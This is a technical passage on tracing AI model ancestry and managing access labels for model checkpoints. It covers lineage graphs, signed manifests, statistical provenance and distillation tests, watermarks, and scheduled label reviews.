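Public records of model ancestry are poor. Hugging Face hosted about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. Naming a base model there is optional, nobody checks the entry, and *modelDNA* cites a finding that over 60 percent of models have no documented parent. Even careful developers make mistakes in their documentation. The documentation of Pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model that researchers use to study training, describes its training data as a text collection with duplicates removed. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found very strong statistical evidence that the model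 learned from the version with duplicates.

### A lineage graph for P

A lineage graph has a point for every file and an arrow from each file that a job read to each file it wrote. A program computes labels by starting with the files that have no parents and following the arrows, giving each file it reaches the join of its parents' labels.

Suppose the laboratory draws its graph in January, when P is new and nobody has tested its hacking skills. P's most sensitive input is its training recipe, so for now P is labeled only "restricted".

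| File | Arrows from | Join |
|---|---|---|
| P | public text, internal documents, restricted recipe | restricted |
| 4-bit copy | P | restricted |
| Security fine-tune | P, internal network logs | restricted |
| P's answers | P, public questions | restricted |
| Student | P's answers | restricted |

In March, a reviewer finds that the student is weaker than public models and reveals little about P, so the reviewer lowers the student's label to public. The laboratory publishes the student and sends the 4-bit copy to a partner company. The graph should keep the join and store the reviewer's decision next to it, along with the evidence and P's label at the time.

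#### Signed manifests

A manifest is a small file that ties a label to one exact checkpoint. It contains the checkpoint's hash (a number, perhaps 256 bits long, computed from the whole file), the hashes of its parent checkpoints, the label, and the name of whoever approved the label. Changing a single weight changes the hash. The laboratory signs the manifest with a secret key, so nobody without the key can alter the label undetected. Before a program opens the checkpoint, the storage system recomputes the hash and checks the signature.

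A label tied to a file's hash survives renaming, but converting the file changes the hash. The storage system then has no manifest for the converted file and should treat it as critical. The conversion program can prevent this by writing a new manifest that lists the old hash as a parent.

A signature shows who vouched for a list of parents, but the list may be incomplete. Engineers can forget to include a parent, so it is safer for the system that runs training jobs to record every file a job opens. An old manifest's signature also stays valid after the file's label rises. Someone could present a manifest from January for a file that has since been labeled critical, so the storage system must check a central list for the latest version of the manifest.

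#### The storage register

The graph doesn't show how many copies of a file exist or where they are. The security chapter of the EU code of practice fills this gap by requiring companies that follow it to keep a register of the devices and places where they store unreleased weights. If the register lists the 4-bit copy on 40 servers and a backup tape, staff know where to tighten access when the copy's label rises.

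The code's exemption for models weaker than public ones could leave some files off the register. The laboratory should list them anyway, because a later evaluation may raise their labels.

### Testing for a missing parent

Statistical tests can suggest where an arrow is missing. Each test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that the suspect model has no connection with P. It computes a p-value, the probability of seeing evidence at least this strong if that hypothesis were true.

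#### Comparing weights

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, and an engineer can reorder them without changing the model's output. Because the starting weights are random, similar units in two unrelated models are in the same position only by chance. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) match each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. The matches are randomly ordered if the models are unrelated, but in a parent and child, each unit tends to match the one in the same position. A random shuffle of only five units would put them all in matching positions once in 120 tries on average, and with thousands of units this would practically never happen.

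Under normal training, this method gives exact p-values, so a laboratory can choose its false alarm rate. Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same architecture and identified all 69 related pairs. One of the descendant models had been trained on 750 billion more tokens.

Someone could defeat the test by reordering the child's hidden units, so Zhu and colleagues designed a second version that compares two sets of activations that any reordering must change in the same way. This version still detected a relationship after they retrained individual layers from scratch, but unlike the first, it doesn't give exact p-values. Neither version can distinguish a parent from a sibling. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) proposes a way to find the direction of descent, based on the idea that if fine-tuning makes a parent better at predicting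 certain text, its children should inherit that improvement.

*modelDNA* needs only 100 to 300 MB from a model with 7 billion weights. It found the right parent for all 13 models in its main test and raised no false alarms in 107 wrong pairings. The sample is small, so the true false alarm rate could be almost 3 percent even if the pairings were independent.

The tool can also estimate the proportions of each source model in a merge. For one model whose maker had published the proportions as 36, 34 and 30 percent, it estimated 37, 35 and 29 percent. But someone has to supply the list of possible source models, and the estimate is misleading if the real ones aren't on it. Zhu and colleagues' method can find individual layers that came from another model, which helps with merges that stack layers.

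#### Comparing outputs

An auditor often can't see a suspect model's weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that gives the suspect and its possible parent the same random prompts and counts how often they produce the same next token. The test classifies the suspect as derived from the parent only if the two agree significantly more often than the suspect does with any of a set of unrelated control models.

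On more than 600 models with up to 4 billion weights, 90 to 95 percent of the matches the test reported were correct, and it found 80 to 90 percent of the true descendants. With only four randomly chosen controls, however, the share of correct matches fell below 10 percent on the more varied of two collections of models. Two medical models can agree often because both learned medicine, so a test of a medical model needs medical controls.

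Kuditipudi and colleagues use the order of the training data to test whether one model descends from another. A model predicts text from late in its training slightly better than text from early on, and its descendants keep traces of this pattern. A developer who shuffled the data and kept a record of the order can look for the same pattern in a suspect model. They tested over 40 descendants, including averages of several fine-tuned models, and the p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ for all but six. Three of the weakest results came from models that fine-tuning had badly damaged.

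This approach could also help with the file of 800,000 unattributed answers. The laboratory would repeat the last part of P's training several times with the data in a different order, then check whether the answers fit P better than they fit the retrained copies. In a trial with a 7-billion-weight model, 640 tokens of text gave a median p-value of about 0.001, though results varied widely. Repeating 1 percent of P's training would take about 10²⁴ operations per copy, so the test would be practical only for important files.

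#### Finding a student's teacher

A student with random starting weights inherits none of P's hidden units, so comparing weights can't reveal that P taught it. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, look at how the student changed during training. For each possible teacher, they compare the student S with an earlier checkpoint R from the same family:

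score = average log S(y) − average log R(y),

where y is the teacher's answer, and S(y) and R(y) are the probabilities that the two models give to its tokens. Suppose the average for P's answers rises from −1.2 to −0.8, while the average for a rival's answers rises from −0.7 to −0.6. The student still finds the rival's answers easier to predict, but P has the higher score, 0.4 against 0.1, and is the likelier teacher.

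The method identified the right teacher out of four candidates for all 19 students in a controlled experiment. Without the earlier checkpoint, the same measure failed every time for two of the three real teachers. The experiment covered only students with a single teacher in the last stage of training, and many real models have several. *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (2026) instead trains sample students with and without the teacher's reasoning and checks which group the suspect model resembles. The two groups separated completely in its experiments.

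#### Watermarks

A text watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's choice of words. A secret key steers each random choice without changing the overall probability of any word, and a student model trained on the text picks up a faint trace of the pattern. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has watermarked the text of Claude models released since August 2026.

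Chang and colleagues test for this trace using only the suspect model's text. They calculate how a small model's weights would have to change to produce that text, and remove the changes common to ordinary models. They compare the remainder with text watermarked using the real key and with text watermarked using each of 999 decoy keys. If the real key is the closest match of the 1,000, the p-value is 0.001.

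At a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent, the test detected 79 percent of students with the type of watermark that was easiest to detect and 45 percent with the hardest. An earlier method detected 29 percent and 1.3 percent, respectively. Quantization, pruning and reinforcement learning did not remove the trace, but further training on ordinary text can hide it from a test that uses only outputs. A student that learned directly from P's probabilities would presumably have no trace, because the watermark affects only which words P outputs.

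| Test | Null hypothesis | Access | Distilled students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | The models started from independent random weights | Both models' weights | Count as independent |
| Nikolić and colleagues | The suspect agrees with P no more than with some control model | Text from all the models | Not the intended use |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | The suspect is independent of the order of P's training data | The order, and the suspect's probabilities or text | Tests covered fine-tuned and averaged models |
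| Rawat and colleagues | The top candidate leads the next by no more than a set margin | The suspect's probabilities, an earlier checkpoint, candidates' answers | Detected, with one teacher |
| Chang and colleagues | The suspect's text holds no information about the key | The suspect's text and the watermarked teacher | Detected, if trained on watermarked text |

#### Which mistake is worse

*modelDNA* uses strict thresholds on the grounds that a false accusation is the worst mistake a public tool can make. Even a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent would produce about 2,900 false matches across Hugging Face. Inside the laboratory, a false match leads only to an unnecessary review, while a missed descendant of P may end up with a public label. The laboratory should therefore use looser thresholds for its own files.

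It also shouldn't lower a label just because a test finds no link. Nikolić and colleagues mainly consider people who aren't trying to hide a model's origin. So does *Stemma* (2026), which presents a similar test that needs only text from the suspect model. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) states that most existing methods rely on rules of thumb and lack rigorous statistical guarantees.

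### Two changes to P's label

In June, testers with better tools discover that P can break into a company's network with little help, and a reviewer raises P to critical. The following March, another company publishes a model that is nearly as good at hacking, and the reviewer lowers P to restricted. The table shows the labels under the provenance rule and the capability rule after testers have examined every file.

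| File | Before June | After the new evaluation (provenance / capability) | After the rival's release (provenance / capability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | restricted | critical / critical | restricted / restricted |
| 4-bit copy | restricted | critical / critical | restricted / restricted |
| Security fine-tune | restricted | critical / critical | restricted / critical |
| Student | public | critical / public | restricted / public |

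The rules give different results for the student in June. The earlier decision to make it public relied on tests that had missed P's hacking skill. Under the provenance rule, that decision lapses and the join applies until someone reviews the student again. Under the capability rule, testers run the new evaluation on the student, find that it is still weak, and leave it public.

The provenance rule is faster than testing every descendant. If every file leads to three more, P has 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 descendants after four generations. At two days per file, one team would need 240 working days to test them all. Under the rule, the laboratory can raise every descendant's label at once, then test the most useful files first and lower their labels where the results allow. The graph also helps if testers find a weakness instead of a skill. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path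 Inference* cites evidence that attacks developed on a base model work better on its fine-tuned descendants than attacks developed on unrelated models.

Labels pass only from parent to child, so P's recipe keeps its restricted label even though the laboratory now knows that it produces a critical model. A reviewer who raises a file's label should therefore also check that file's ancestors.

The rival's release doesn't change what any of these files can do. The capability rule lowers P's label only if the laboratory defines its levels relative to public models, as the savings rule does. The security fine-tune then stays critical because its extra training made it better at hacking than the rival's model. The provenance rule wrongly lowers the fine-tune's label along with P's. It is safer to pass label increases down the graph automatically but review each child before lowering its label.

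#### Copies that nobody can recall

The security fine-tune never left the laboratory, so staff can restrict every registered copy within hours. The partner company can delete its 4-bit copy and confirm the deletion in writing, but the laboratory can't verify that no other copy exists. If the laboratory had put a distinct watermark in the partner's weights before sending them, it might at least be able to trace a leak.

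Nobody can withdraw the student model now that it has been published. If its label rises to critical, the laboratory's own staff can't open a file that anyone else can download, so a reviewer should lower the label again. The new evaluation still matters for files the laboratory hasn't released, such as the rest of P's answers or a stronger student trained on them.

### Expiry dates and scheduled review

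If labels rise automatically and fall only after a review, they will creep upward unless someone schedules the reviews. American officials who classify a document must set a date or event for its declassification, usually within ten years and at most 25. A document based on several sources takes the latest of their dates, much as it takes the highest of their labels. A high label with no date can last forever, but a document with no new material added will eventually reach its declassification date.

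For checkpoints, the date should trigger a review instead of lowering the label automatically, because public models may improve more slowly than expected. The savings rule suggests holding the review after 16 months, when, on the earlier figures, the cost of matching P falls to the $100 million threshold for critical files. The review should happen sooner if a comparable model is released. Private data needs a separate date, because its sensitivity doesn't decline in the same way.

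Lowered labels need review dates too, as long as the laboratory still controls the files, because a test from last year doesn't cover tools that have appeared since.

Suppose the laboratory creates 100 critical files a month. Without reviews, it has 3,600 after three years. If it reviews each file every 12 months and downgrades or deletes 80 percent of them each time, it has about 1,500 after three years, and the number hardly grows after that. By then, reviewers handle about 125 files a month. They can save time by reviewing closely related files together and by deleting hourly checkpoints that nobody needs. The laboratory should keep a deleted file's manifest, because the labels of the file's descendants still depend on it.
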